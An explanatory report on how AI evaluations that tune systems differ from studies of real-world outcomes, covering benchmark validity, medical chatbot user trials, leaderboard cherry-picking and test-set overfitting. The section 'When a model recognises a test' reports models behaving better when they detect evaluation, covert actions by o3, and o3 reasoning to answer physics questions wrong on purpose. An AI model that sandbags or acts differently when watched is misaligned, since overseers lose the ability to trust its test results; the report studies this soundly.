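# Separating the evaluations that tune an AI system from the evaluation of its outcomes in real use

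## Evaluating to improve a system and evaluating to judge its effects

Evaluating an artificial intelligence (AI) system means finding out what it can do, how it behaves, and what happens when people use it. Developers evaluate constantly while they build. They change something, run a test, and keep the change if the score goes up. Hospitals, schools and governments evaluate to decide whether to buy or allow a system, so they want to know what it will do for patients, pupils or citizens. Both activities are called evaluation, and often the same score is used for both. A developer produces the score to choose between two versions of a program, and it is later cited as evidence that the program is good for people.

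In this report, a *tuning evaluation* is a test whose results developers use to choose, train or adjust a system. An *outcome evaluation* is a study of how a system's use affects people or organisations.

### Models, systems and the places where people use them

An invented example, with invented figures, illustrates the basic terms. Suppose a network of clinics offers patients an assistant that advises them how urgently they need care. A patient types in her symptoms, the assistant asks a few questions, and it then recommends an ambulance, a same-day visit, an appointment later in the week, or rest at home.

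The assistant is built around a *model*. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation. Most current models learn to do this from data. Patients always use the model as part of a *system*, which also includes its instructions, tools, interface and safeguards. In the invented clinic network, these are written instructions on tone and caution, a link to the appointment calendar, a chat window, and a rule that passes any mention of chest pain to a nurse. Another network could license the same model and build a very different system around it.

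A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models or systems. The invented assistant's developer has a benchmark of 500 written cases, each with a level of urgency that a panel of doctors agreed on. The score is the share of cases in which the assistant picks the same level. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), treats automated benchmarking as one type of evaluation, for which consistent practices are only beginning to emerge. Benchmarks are so common, however, that many people think they are the only type.

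The *context of use* is everything around the system when it is in use: the users, their tasks, the workflow, the institution and the other tools. For the invented assistant, it includes a parent with a feverish child at two in the morning, a patient writing in his second language, a receptionist who may overrule the advice, and whether any same-day appointments are left. The 500 written cases contain none of this. If the score rises from 89 to 92 per cent, the developer has some reason to prefer the new version, but the network's managers still don't know whether people with appendicitis reach a surgeon sooner.

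### Scriven's distinction

Educational researchers met this problem in the 1960s. New textbooks and teaching methods had cost millions of dollars, and evaluators then compared pupils who used them with pupils who did not. *Evaluation In Instructional Design* (Johnson and Dick, 2012) recounts that many pupils had learned very little from the new material, and that leading figures in the field concluded that someone should have found the problems sooner.

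The philosopher of science Michael Scriven gave the two uses of evaluation the names they still have in a 1967 essay on school curricula, which later appeared in German as *Die Methodologie der Evaluation* (1972). Scriven separates the goal of evaluation, which is always the same, from its roles, which vary. The goal is to establish how good something is, whether it is better than the alternatives and whether it justifies its cost, and the logic is the same for a coffee machine as for a curriculum. In *formative* evaluation, the institution developing the curriculum keeps the results and uses them to improve it. In *summative* evaluation, the results go to people outside the institution, such as school officials deciding whether the finished curriculum is enough of an improvement over its rivals to pay for.

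*The Many Functions of Evaluation in Education* (Phillips, 2018) credits the evaluator Bob Stake with the popular version of the distinction between formative and summative evaluation. The evaluation is formative when the cook tastes the soup and summative when the customer tastes it.

Scriven disagreed with the psychologist Lee Cronbach, who held that evaluation does more good while a course can still be changed than once it is on the market. Scriven's counterexample was some successful but racist primary-school books of the late 1950s. Revisions would not have fixed them, and it took a negative summative evaluation to get them out of the schools. There is a good case for Cronbach's view too. Phillips, who worked with him at Stanford, describes a visit from officials of a developing country that had built television transmitters to bring literacy programmes to remote villages. They wanted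 help with a summative evaluation. Cronbach asked whether the government would close the programme if it was working badly. That was out of the question, so a summative evaluation would have been of little use, and the group advised the visitors to spend the money on finding out how to improve the broadcasts.

Whether an evaluation is formative or summative depends on its purpose, and people can interpret any test in either way. Clinton and Hattie (2024), in *Revisiting and Expanding Scriven's Fallacies About Formative and Summative Evaluation*, list sorting the tests themselves into formative and summative ones among the standard misreadings. They also repeat Scriven's warning against treating formative work as the casual kind, since a developer who relies on sloppy measurements will make the wrong changes.

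Tuning evaluation is formative evaluation as AI developers practise it, but outcome evaluation is narrower than summative evaluation. An official who approves a system because of its test score has made a summative judgement without seeing any outcomes. A single study can sometimes serve both formative and summative purposes. Scriven points out that a field trial of a draft curriculum, if the developers do it well, can amount to a summative evaluation of that draft.

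### Compass and certificate

AI practitioners seem to have arrived at something like Scriven's division without his vocabulary. In *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 people (eight in research, eight in product development and three in policy) who had used benchmarks or decided against them. All of them used benchmarks to compare models. For researchers, that comparison was often enough. One team leader said that a paper will not get published if its method fails to beat the benchmark. People who had to release a product or advise a government wanted more, and many built their own tests or turned to human evaluation.

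A bad score could also stop a model (one engineer called it a "hammer blow"), but a good score did not clear it for release. A software developer, however, said he had never seen anyone launch or hold back a product because of a benchmark. A doctoral student who worked on medical benchmarks reported that multiple-choice questions were a poor measure of how models performed in clinical settings. Another engineer compared a benchmark score to body weight, which is useful for tracking one person from week to week but misleading for comparing the health of two people.

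Hardy and colleagues held 19 interviews, all with people in the United States and nearly all with men, which is too narrow a sample to establish how common these habits are. They recruited partly through acquaintances and social media, and held the interviews in September 2024, when models were far weaker than they are now. The study does show that the same instrument satisfied one group and failed another, a pattern that needs explaining.

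Sanmi Koyejo, a Stanford computer scientist who co-wrote that study, offered an explanation in 2026. In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo argues that benchmarks have two possible jobs. A benchmark used as a compass shows a developer which of two models is better, so it only has to rank them correctly. When a benchmark is used as a certificate, to assure somebody that a model is good enough for a given purpose, its score has to be meaningful in itself. It therefore depends on construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the quality its makers say it does.

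Koyejo's main evidence is a 2019 experiment in which Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for ImageNet, a well-known benchmark of photographs. Existing models scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set, but their ranking hardly changed. Koyejo calls the benchmark "a bad thermometer and a good compass". He cautions that the new photographs were a harder sample from the same task, and that the ranking can still become unreliable when some developers train towards a test more than others do, or when every model scores near the top.

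Problems start when people take a score produced for one purpose and use it for the other. Koyejo classifies uses of a score by who acts on it, the builder or an outside decision-maker, and by whether they read it as a direction or as a level. Builders mostly need a direction and outsiders mostly need a level, so people confuse who uses a score with what it is used for. The mistakes happen in the other two cases, when builders read a score as a level or outsiders read it as a direction. If the managers of the invented clinic network choose a model because it tops a ranking, they have read a direction as a level, and the best of twelve models may still be unfit to advise patients.

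Koyejo also asks who is harmed when each kind of evaluation goes wrong. A team that misreads a formative score loses a training cycle pursuing a gain that didn't exist, and that loss stays inside the company. When somebody wrongly clears a system for use, the harm usually falls on people who had no part in the measurement. In the invented network, a misread test score might waste a week of a developer's time, while a mistaken launch might leave a child with meningitis at home overnight.

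Regulators have the hardest position. A company that distrusts a benchmark can run a pilot before deciding, but a regulator often has to rely on public, standardized evidence before release, or on audits, recalls and liability after the damage has begun. It also has to expect companies to optimize for whatever threshold it writes into a rule, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Certificates in this demanding sense exist for medical devices and aircraft, but Koyejo thinks people mostly do not yet know how to build one for open-ended AI systems.

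Formative errors do not always stay with the developer. Koyejo concedes that chasing a benchmark can shape a product that later harms users, but adds that someone must first decide to release it. That is true when a developer tunes on stored test cases, but not when it tunes on the public. If the maker of the invented assistant tries new instructions on a tenth of its patients to see whether they work better, a bad guess harms those patients before anyone has decided to release the new instructions.

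### Who runs the evaluation

The image of the cook and the customer conflates an evaluation's purpose with who carries it out, but the two can vary separately. A cook may taste the soup to decide whether to serve it, and a customer may come into the kitchen to advise on the salt. For the invented clinic assistant, the four combinations of purpose and evaluator might look like this.

| | The developer runs it | An outsider runs it |
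|---|---|---|
| **To tune the system** | The developer scores every new version on its 500 written cases and keeps the better one. | A testing laboratory scores the assistant on cases that the developer has never seen and reports the weak spots. |
| **To judge outcomes** | The developer switches the assistant on in half of the clinics, chosen at random, and compares how long urgent patients wait for care. | A university team runs such a comparison and publishes the result. |

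Outsiders commonly help with tuning. In July 2026 NIST, a government body, began a programme to help developers. According to its *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE) Overview & Road Map* (2026), the programme scores models that developers volunteer, using data they cannot see. Clinton and Hattie set out Scriven's ladder of formative evaluation, which begins with an author's own corrections and ends with outside experts running systematic experiments with the people who will use the product. Every step on the ladder is formative because the product can still change.

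A developer can also measure outcomes. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes trials from benchmarks by method. A benchmark checks a model's outputs against a fixed test set, while a trial randomly assigns people to have access to AI or not and measures the effect on their behaviour, performance or wellbeing. This definition doesn't depend on who assigns the participants, so a company's live experiment on its own users qualifies if it measures something that matters to them. If the hypothetical developer counts only the messages patients send, it measures their use of the assistant but not the effect on their care.

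An outside laboratory may not measure outcomes at all. Suppose a university with no ties to the invented developer writes 500 new cases and publishes a ranking of assistants. Its independence guards against a developer's temptation to pick flattering tests, but the ranking is still based on answers to written cases. Benchmarks meant to measure effects on people have the same limit. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) observes that they often score isolated responses and so miss patterns such as a system encouraging a user's dependence over many conversations.

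Managers who must decide about a system want to know, as Schwartz and Waters (2026) put it in *Real-World AI Evaluation*, what happens when people use the tool in their setting. They seldom get an answer. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) found that static benchmarks were used in release decisions, marketing, procurement guidelines and public policy. They also cite a count from the end of 2023 in which fewer than 6 per cent of generative AI evaluations considered how people interact with the system. That count is old for this field, but it shows how little attention users had received when many of today's evaluation practices formed.

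Bengio and colleagues call the consequence an "evaluation gap", meaning that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the world. Among the evidence they cite is a study in which language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. In another study, models with strong benchmark results still gave some clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses in more than 300,000 real medical interactions. The medical result shows that strong benchmark scores do not rule out such failures, but without a rate it does not show how common they are. As Bengio and colleagues describe them, both studies examined what the models wrote. An outcome evaluation would be needed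 to find out whether patients followed the unsafe advice and what happened to them if they did.

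## Why correct answers may not lead to good outcomes

Suppose the developer of the invented clinic assistant has never adjusted it to suit the 500 written cases, so the score of 92 per cent accurately measures how well it answers them. Even then, the score is evidence of good outcomes for patients only if several other conditions hold. The doctors' agreed answers must capture what makes advice good. A patient must describe her symptoms well enough for the assistant to reach the right answer, then understand the answer and act on it. The assistant must behave with her as it did in the test. The average score must also hold for patients like her, and the benefit must last.

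*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain of inferences about AI agents, which are systems that use software tools to carry out a task over many steps. People infer an agent's capability from its score, then infer from that capability that it will be useful and safe in the world. Either inference can fail on its own. An agent may earn its score by finding the answers online. A capable agent may be useless in practice because it gets stuck on pop-up windows. Another may complete most customer requests but occasionally refund more than double the correct amount. Pass-or-fail scoring hides much of this. For example, it gives zero both to a coding agent that makes a small typing error and to one that deletes a whole branch of a project.

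### What the scoring rule leaves out

A computer can check whether a program works, so software seems easy to test. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks from real open-source projects. In each task, an agent reads a report of a problem and changes the code to fix it, and an automated grader runs tests on the result. In a real project, a maintainer also reads the change and decides whether to merge it into the program.

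In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, published a comparison of the two judgements. Four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes, most of which had passed the grader. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know whether a human or an AI had written each change, and they accepted only 68 per cent of the human-written ones. Merge decisions evidently depend a good deal on the reviewer. METR therefore measured the models against the human rate, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34 per cent of the time would score 50 per cent.

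Even after that adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. Their acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the grader's score. Some rejections concerned style, which the grader did not check, such as long-winded code or code that ignored the project's conventions. In other cases the change broke something else or did not fix the reported problem, and the tests missed these failures even though they were meant to detect them.

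The agents had only one attempt, whereas human contributors usually get comments and try again, so METR does not conclude that agents are incapable of writing acceptable code. It expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems. The maintainers also worked without their usual automated checks and may have recognised some of the old human changes, but METR told them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the agents. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, so 24 points may not be the gap for today's agents. METR found some sign that acceptance was rising more slowly than scores, but the difference was no longer statistically significant when it counted only the best models of their time. The better-supported finding is that a score of 60 per cent does not mean an agent can resolve 60 per cent of a project's problems.

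A scoring rule can also reject good work. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a harder replacement for the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but withdrew the recommendation after an audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which reports the audit, estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken. Some tests require details that the instructions never mention, so working code fails, while others check so little that unfinished code passes. Leading models had reached a pass rate of 80.3 per cent on the 731 public tasks. If 30 per cent of those tasks are broken, a model with that pass rate must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the public set.

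These are problems of construct validity. The grader measures whether code passes certain tests, but readers take the score as a measure of good software. Mondal and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured*, use the term *proxy displacement* for treating a convenient measure as the quality itself without evidence that the two are correlated. One of their examples is code generators that did well on functional tests but left security holes in nearly 40 per cent of their solutions. Another is an algorithm that used the cost of patients' care as a proxy for their medical need, so too few Black patients got into the programme it served.

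Mondal and Bhardwaj partly agree that developers should write better tests, but they point out that a harder test of cost still doesn't measure medical need. That seems right for the medical example. It is less obvious for code, where a benchmark could add security scans, style checks, or an AI reviewer that imitates maintainers. Somebody would still have to compare the new scores with real maintainers' decisions, as METR did with the old ones, before treating the new scores as a measure of acceptable code.

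The benchmark for the hypothetical clinic assistant also has a scoring flaw, because it treats all wrong answers alike. Sending a healthy child to hospital counts as one wrong answer in 500, and so does leaving a child with meningitis at home.

### When people use the system

Even a sound scoring rule usually measures only what the system does by itself. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, February 2026) tested three large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, and followed medical advice from the models to the people using them.

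Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, including one about a student with a sudden, very severe headache. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions each scenario might indicate. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine themselves as the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had in mind. They randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use anything they would normally use at home, which for most meant a search engine or their own knowledge. Each participant answered one or two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group.

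The table gives the percentage of cases in which at least one relevant condition came up.

| | Model working alone | Model in conversation with a user | User's final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | below 34.5 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | below 34.5 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | below 34.5 |

Part of the loss occurred because users gave the models less information than the full scenario contained. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the relevant information, and in only seven of those 16 did the user mention further symptoms later. A doctor would have asked for the missing information. The users had the whole scenario in front of them, so they left things out because they did not know what mattered or did not think to say it.

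Users also left some of the models' correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and about a third of those were correct. Of the conditions that users listed, 38.7 per cent were correct, only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random.

The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

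The table is also relevant to Koyejo's argument that a benchmark can be a useful guide to which model is better even when its scores are inaccurate. Command R+ was the weakest of the three models working alone, but it named a relevant condition most often in conversations with users. The margins of error for the conversation results are about six points either way, so the order of the models in conversation is uncertain. Still, someone choosing between these models by their solo scores would have had little reason to expect the choice to help users.

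The control group did better than the AI users at naming conditions, with 1.76 times the odds of getting at least one right. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do, which matters more to a patient. Across all groups, about 43 per cent of these choices were right, against 20 per cent for blind guessing. Working alone, the models chose the right course of action only 56.3 per cent of the time on average, so the drop from model to user was much smaller than in naming conditions. Quoting only the fall in naming conditions, from 95 per cent to under 35, leaves out this smaller drop.

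#### Why exam questions and simulated patients gave no warning

Bean and colleagues checked whether a benchmark would have predicted these results. They tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is made up of medical licensing exam questions. The models usually scored above 60 per cent, roughly the pass mark for humans. In several cases, a model scored over 80 per cent on the questions about a scenario's conditions, but fewer than 20 per cent of its users got the scenario right.

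The writer of a medical exam question has already chosen the facts that matter, put them into medical language and supplied a short list of answers. In real use, much of this work falls to the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this missing stage the "preformulation gap". A chatbot can miss a warning sign, or reassure someone it should have alarmed, before anyone has turned the complaint into the kind of case a benchmark contains. The exam also ends once the model has answered, whereas a patient still has to decide whether to believe the answer.

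Developers often use simulated patients to stand in for real users. A second language model gets the scenario, plays the patient and talks to the model being tested. Bean and colleagues ran 300 such conversations. The simulated patients chose the right course of action 57.3 per cent of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7 per cent of the time, far better than the human participants did.

The simulated patients' scores were too high, and they were also a poor guide to which scenarios give people trouble. Among GPT-4o users, real people scored only about three points higher in choosing what to do on scenarios where the simulated patients scored ten points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two sets of scores with any of the three models. The simulated patients also varied far less than the human participants. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and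 scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. Some human participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, and one deliberately held back information to see whether the model would reach the right answer without it. A language model playing a patient probably reports its scenario more completely and reads the reply more carefully than most people do, although the study did not test that explanation directly.

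The human experiment also differed from real life. Participants were paid £2.25 to act out imagined situations, and none of them was frightened or in pain. Someone with a real headache can say more about it than someone reading a description, but may also find it harder to type. Nobody received care afterwards, so the study could measure participants' decisions but not health outcomes.

Medical training does not reliably prevent the loss. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of people working with large language models in medicine and found that a human with AI did not always do better than the AI alone. They call the evidence preliminary and highly uncertain.

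### Does this still hold for newer models?

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, and all three models they tested are now long out of date. When the study appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson, citing internal data, said the company's current models were significantly better at health questions and made far fewer errors in potentially urgent situations, according to The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). There is little reason to doubt that the models have improved, but it is harder to find out how much the improvement benefits the people who use them, because most recent tests don't involve users.

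In October 2026, Cai, Bi and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, on 50 written cases in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that the tool recommended too little urgency in 52 per cent of emergencies, including cases of impending respiratory failure.

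That figure depends partly on how the researchers built the test. They used 60 cases and varied each one in sixteen ways, such as by adding a relative who plays down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that ChatGPT Health underrated one of the four emergencies among the plain versions of the cases, and that four is too few to support any percentage. In the same study, six other recent models gave answers within the acceptable range on the plain cases 81.8 per cent of the time with the original structured prompts and 78.7 per cent with ordinary free text.

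Accuracy in free text varied more with the information available. The models got 84.7 per cent right when a case included objective data and 72.6 per cent when it gave symptoms only. People at home often have only symptoms to report, and Bean and colleagues found that they leave some out. If the pattern carries over to real conversations, an average over well-documented cases will overstate the accuracy patients get, even from a much better model.

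*Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports four small Google studies, with 163 participants in total, that address the missing information. People liked a chatbot that asked about their situation first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. In a blinded, randomized comparison, they rated such a chatbot more helpful and relevant than an ordinary one.

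A larger experiment followed in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), which randomly gave 802 American adults either a minimally instructed chatbot or an agent that led them through a structured preparation for a doctor's appointment. The agent's responses fitted the patient's health context in 98.9 per cent of cases, against 90.4 per cent for the plain chatbot. Both ran on the same model, so the difference came from what the developers had built around it, and a benchmark of the model alone would have missed it. But the study compared one chatbot with another and measured preparation for a visit, so it doesn't show whether either chatbot helps people decide if they need a visit.

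Google has also tested a chatbot with patients at a hospital. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on the safety grounds set in advance, although they corrected or added to as many as six. This is reassuring about a supervised chatbot at one hospital, but the study had no comparison group, and patients using a chatbot at home have no doctor watching.

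Taken together, the newer work makes it plausible that a system that asks better questions can recover some of the information that users failed to give in 2024. It does not show that people with a current model choose the right level of care more often than people without one. A much larger study, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, compared AI assistance with ordinary internet search. Its registry entry lists 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025, but no results seem to have appeared yet. Until a comparison like this has published results for recent models, the managers of the invented clinic network would be wise to assume that some loss remains and to measure it with their own patients.

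### When a model recognises a test

The model's own behaviour, like the scoring and the people involved, can differ between a test and real use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish the two, and a model with this ability may behave better when it detects a test.

A little algebra shows why this is awkward. Let *p* be the share of test conversations that the model recognises as tests. Let *a* be its rate of misbehaviour in those conversations, and *b* its rate when it takes the situation to be real. The tester observes

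observed rate = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

but wants to know *b*, since that is the rate users will meet. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2 per cent of test conversations. If it never recognises a test, then *b* is also 2 per cent. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves perfectly in all of those, the misbehaviour must all come from the remaining tenth, and *b* is 20 per cent. Both models produce the same test result. Running ten times as many conversations would make the 2 per cent more precise without helping to tell the two models apart.

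A tester therefore needs evidence about how often the model recognises tests and how much its behaviour changes when it does. Testers usually estimate the frequency by reading the reasoning a model writes before it acts and counting the passages that mention a test. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports a result suggesting that this count can be far too low. The AI company Anthropic examined its model Mythos Preview with tools that interpret a model's internal activity. It found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness at a rate of 6.5 per cent, against 0.8 per cent for awareness that the model put into words. The 6.5 per cent is itself an estimate, because the tools are imperfect and there is no independent record of what the model had recognised. Even so, a model's failure to mention a test in its written reasoning is only weak evidence that it mistook the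 test for real use.

To measure how much awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour, Apollo and OpenAI jointly edited the reasoning of o3, an older OpenAI model. When they removed passages about being in a test, the rate of covert actions (actions the model hid) rose from 13.2 to 24.2 per cent. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5 to 18.6 per cent. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, these results are better evidence of cause than a correlation between awareness and good conduct would be. However, the edited reasoning may differ from what the model would have produced.

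Apollo tests models for AI companies and uses these findings to argue that outside testers should get deeper access, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. The experiments also concern misconduct, mainly deception, and they give no reason to think that a chatbot knows more medicine during an exam than in ordinary use. But tests of ability can be distorted too. Kirgis and colleagues cite a case in which o3 reasoned that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrong to avoid a penalty for doing too well, so the test would have underestimated its ability.

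### Averages and short-term gains

An evaluation result can be accurate for users as a whole but wrong for many of them. Suppose nine-tenths of the clinic network's patients write in their first language, and the invented assistant gives the right advice to 95 per cent of them and 65 per cent of the rest. It is then right for 92 per cent of patients overall, but those in the smaller group get wrong advice seven times as often as the others. A manager could not tell this from the overall figure. Mondal and Bhardwaj call this *distributional concealment*.

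*Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (2026) reports an experiment in urban India that shows the same thing happening with preferences, which developers often use as a measure of quality. Participants compared two chatbots called Verity and Max. Overall, 54 per cent preferred Max, which was not significantly different from an even split. But preferences differed greatly by education, with more educated participants tending to prefer Verity and less educated participants tending to prefer Max. Some participants distrusted Verity because it began by telling them they needed no medicine. One thought it seemed like a scam, and another said they would have to see a doctor afterwards for real treatment. A developer who looked only at the total would conclude that the choice of chatbot hardly mattered, even though it might determine whether a particular patient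 took the advice.

An average can also hide differences between places. Mondal and Bhardwaj cite a widely used model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model had done well in its maker's validation, but in use it missed 67 per cent of sepsis cases while setting off alerts for 18 per cent of patients.

They draw on 28 cases of this kind from education, healthcare, software and law. All 28 are failures, and some involve older predictive systems rather than generative AI, so the collection is good evidence that such failures happen but doesn't show how often. Breaking results down by group can mislead, because figures for small groups are noisy and anyone who checks enough groups will find a bad result by chance. Naming the groups that matter before looking at the results helps.

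Mondal and Bhardwaj use the term *temporal collapse* for mistaking what people can do with an AI system's help for a lasting ability. The distinction matters in schools, where pupils solve practice problems to learn how to solve others. It doesn't matter for some other tools. For example, a patient who gets good advice about a fever doesn't need to be able to work it out alone.

Hamsa Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment with high school mathematics students, published in *PNAS* in 2025 as *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*. Some students practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, others used a version of the same model instructed to give hints and withhold answers, and a control group had no AI. Both AI groups did better than the control group on the practice problems. On a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did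 worse than the control group, apparently because they had relied on it for answers. The hints version largely avoided this harm.

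## How tuning against a test makes its scores misleading

So far, the developer of the invented clinic assistant has not used the 500 written cases to choose changes to the system. In practice, developers routinely use a test like this to decide which changes to keep. The more decisions they base on it, the less reliably its scores predict how the system would do on new cases, even ones of exactly the same kind.

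### The best of twenty versions

Suppose the assistant is at an early stage and the developer has written 20 versions of its instructions. All 20 are equally good. Each would choose the right level of urgency in 60 per cent of all the cases that doctors could write. The 500 cases are only a sample of those, so each version's score will land a little above or below 60. The typical size of this error, the standard error, is

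√(0.6 × 0.4 / 500) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 percentage points.

The developer tests all 20 and keeps the one with the highest score. If the versions' errors are independent, the highest of 20 such scores averages 1.87 standard errors, or about 4 points, above the true value. The developer therefore reports about 64 per cent for a version that will get 60 per cent of new cases right. This bias arises without any cheating, because the developer chose the highest of 20 scores, each of which was a fair estimate before that choice.

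The table shows how many points this adds on average for equally good versions with independent errors.

| Versions tested | Test of 500 cases | Test of 2,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 4.1 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 5.5 | 2.7 |

Real versions of one system rarely make independent errors, because they share a model and tend to fail on the same cases. Luck that they all share doesn't affect which one scores highest. If the correlation between their scores is 0.75, the 4 points shrink to 2.

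Picking the highest score is still sensible when the versions differ in quality. Suppose their true accuracies also vary, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The best of 20 scores will then be about 5.8 points above the average, but only about half of that, 2.9 points, will be real improvement. A developer who trusts the score will think the gain is twice as large as it is. One remedy is to score the chosen version once more on a *held-out test*, made of material kept out of training and tuning.

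### Private tries on a public leaderboard

A 2025 dispute over the website Chatbot Arena showed how this can happen on a public leaderboard. Anyone can type a request on the site, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into ratings for a leaderboard that AI companies and the press follow closely. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) analysed records of about 2 million of these contests and found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions under false names and publishing a score only for the version they chose to release. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it launched Llama 4, and Google had ten during the first three months of 2025. The researchers found no private versions from academic laboratories.

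How much a company gains from this is hard to establish. Singh and colleagues simulated it but reported the result inconsistently, as about 100 rating points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena, which runs the leaderboard, replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread between versions that the researchers had picked arbitrarily. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes.

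The researchers also tried it on the real site by submitting two identical copies of a small model, which got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. Arena correctly answered that the margins of error, roughly 20 points either way, overlap, so the ratings don't show a difference in quality. The 17-point gap is noise, but that doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that submits many versions and keeps the highest-rated one benefits from such noise. Two different versions of a larger model got 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between, and some of that gap may be real.

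Arena has a better defence because people keep voting. Votes cast after a company has chosen a version played no part in that choice, so the inflation in the score fades as they accumulate. On a fixed test, the inflation remains. If the developer of the invented assistant runs the winning version on the same 500 cases again, it will mostly get the same cases right and keep its 4 points. Arena also promised that if a company had tested more than ten versions at once, its model's score would be marked as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

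The two sides also disagree about access. Arena says that its testing rules have been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many versions as the site has room for. Singh and colleagues think only some companies knew this. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, and several of the researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, was disappointed that Arena's first response didn't address the cherry-picking. He pointed out that the withheld scores would help people judge how well each company builds models. They would also help settle the argument about size, because outsiders need them to check either side's estimate against the companies' actual choices.

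### When each result guides the next version

In the invented example, the developer wrote all 20 versions before testing any of them, which makes the scores fairly easy to correct. Anyone who knows the number of versions can widen the margin of error to match. Usually, though, a developer sees one version's score before writing the next. This is *adaptive reuse*, testing repeatedly on the same material while earlier results guide later changes. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) gives everyday examples, such as adjusting training settings and deciding when to stop training. The usual corrections no longer apply, because each new version depends on earlier results from the same test.

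Test scores can be much less accurate when a developer uses earlier scores to choose later versions than when all the versions are fixed beforehand. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (Feldman, Frostig and Hardt, 2019) compares how fast the largest error can grow in the two cases, for *k* versions and a test of *n* items. If the versions are fixed beforehand, it grows at most in proportion to √(log *k* / *n*). If each version can depend on earlier scores, it can grow in proportion to √(*k* / *n*). Going from 100 versions to 10,000 multiplies the first quantity by 1.4 and the second by 10.

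An extreme case shows where the second rate comes from. Suppose a contestant who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 500 yes-or-no questions. He fills in 100 answer sheets at random and learns only the total score of each. All of them score close to 50 per cent, and the luckiest gets about 56. He then reverses all the answers on every sheet that scored below half, so that each of the 100 sheets now agrees with the answer key slightly more often than not. Finally, he makes a new sheet from the majority answer to each question. This sheet will score about 64 per cent, or about 79 if he starts with 500 random sheets, but he would still get only half of any new questions right.

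The trick works because every score gives the contestant a little information about the answer key, even though the contestant never sees a correct answer. After the reversals, each sheet has an edge over guessing of roughly 1/√*n*. A majority vote over *k* sheets multiplies that edge by roughly √*k*, which gives √(*k* / *n*).

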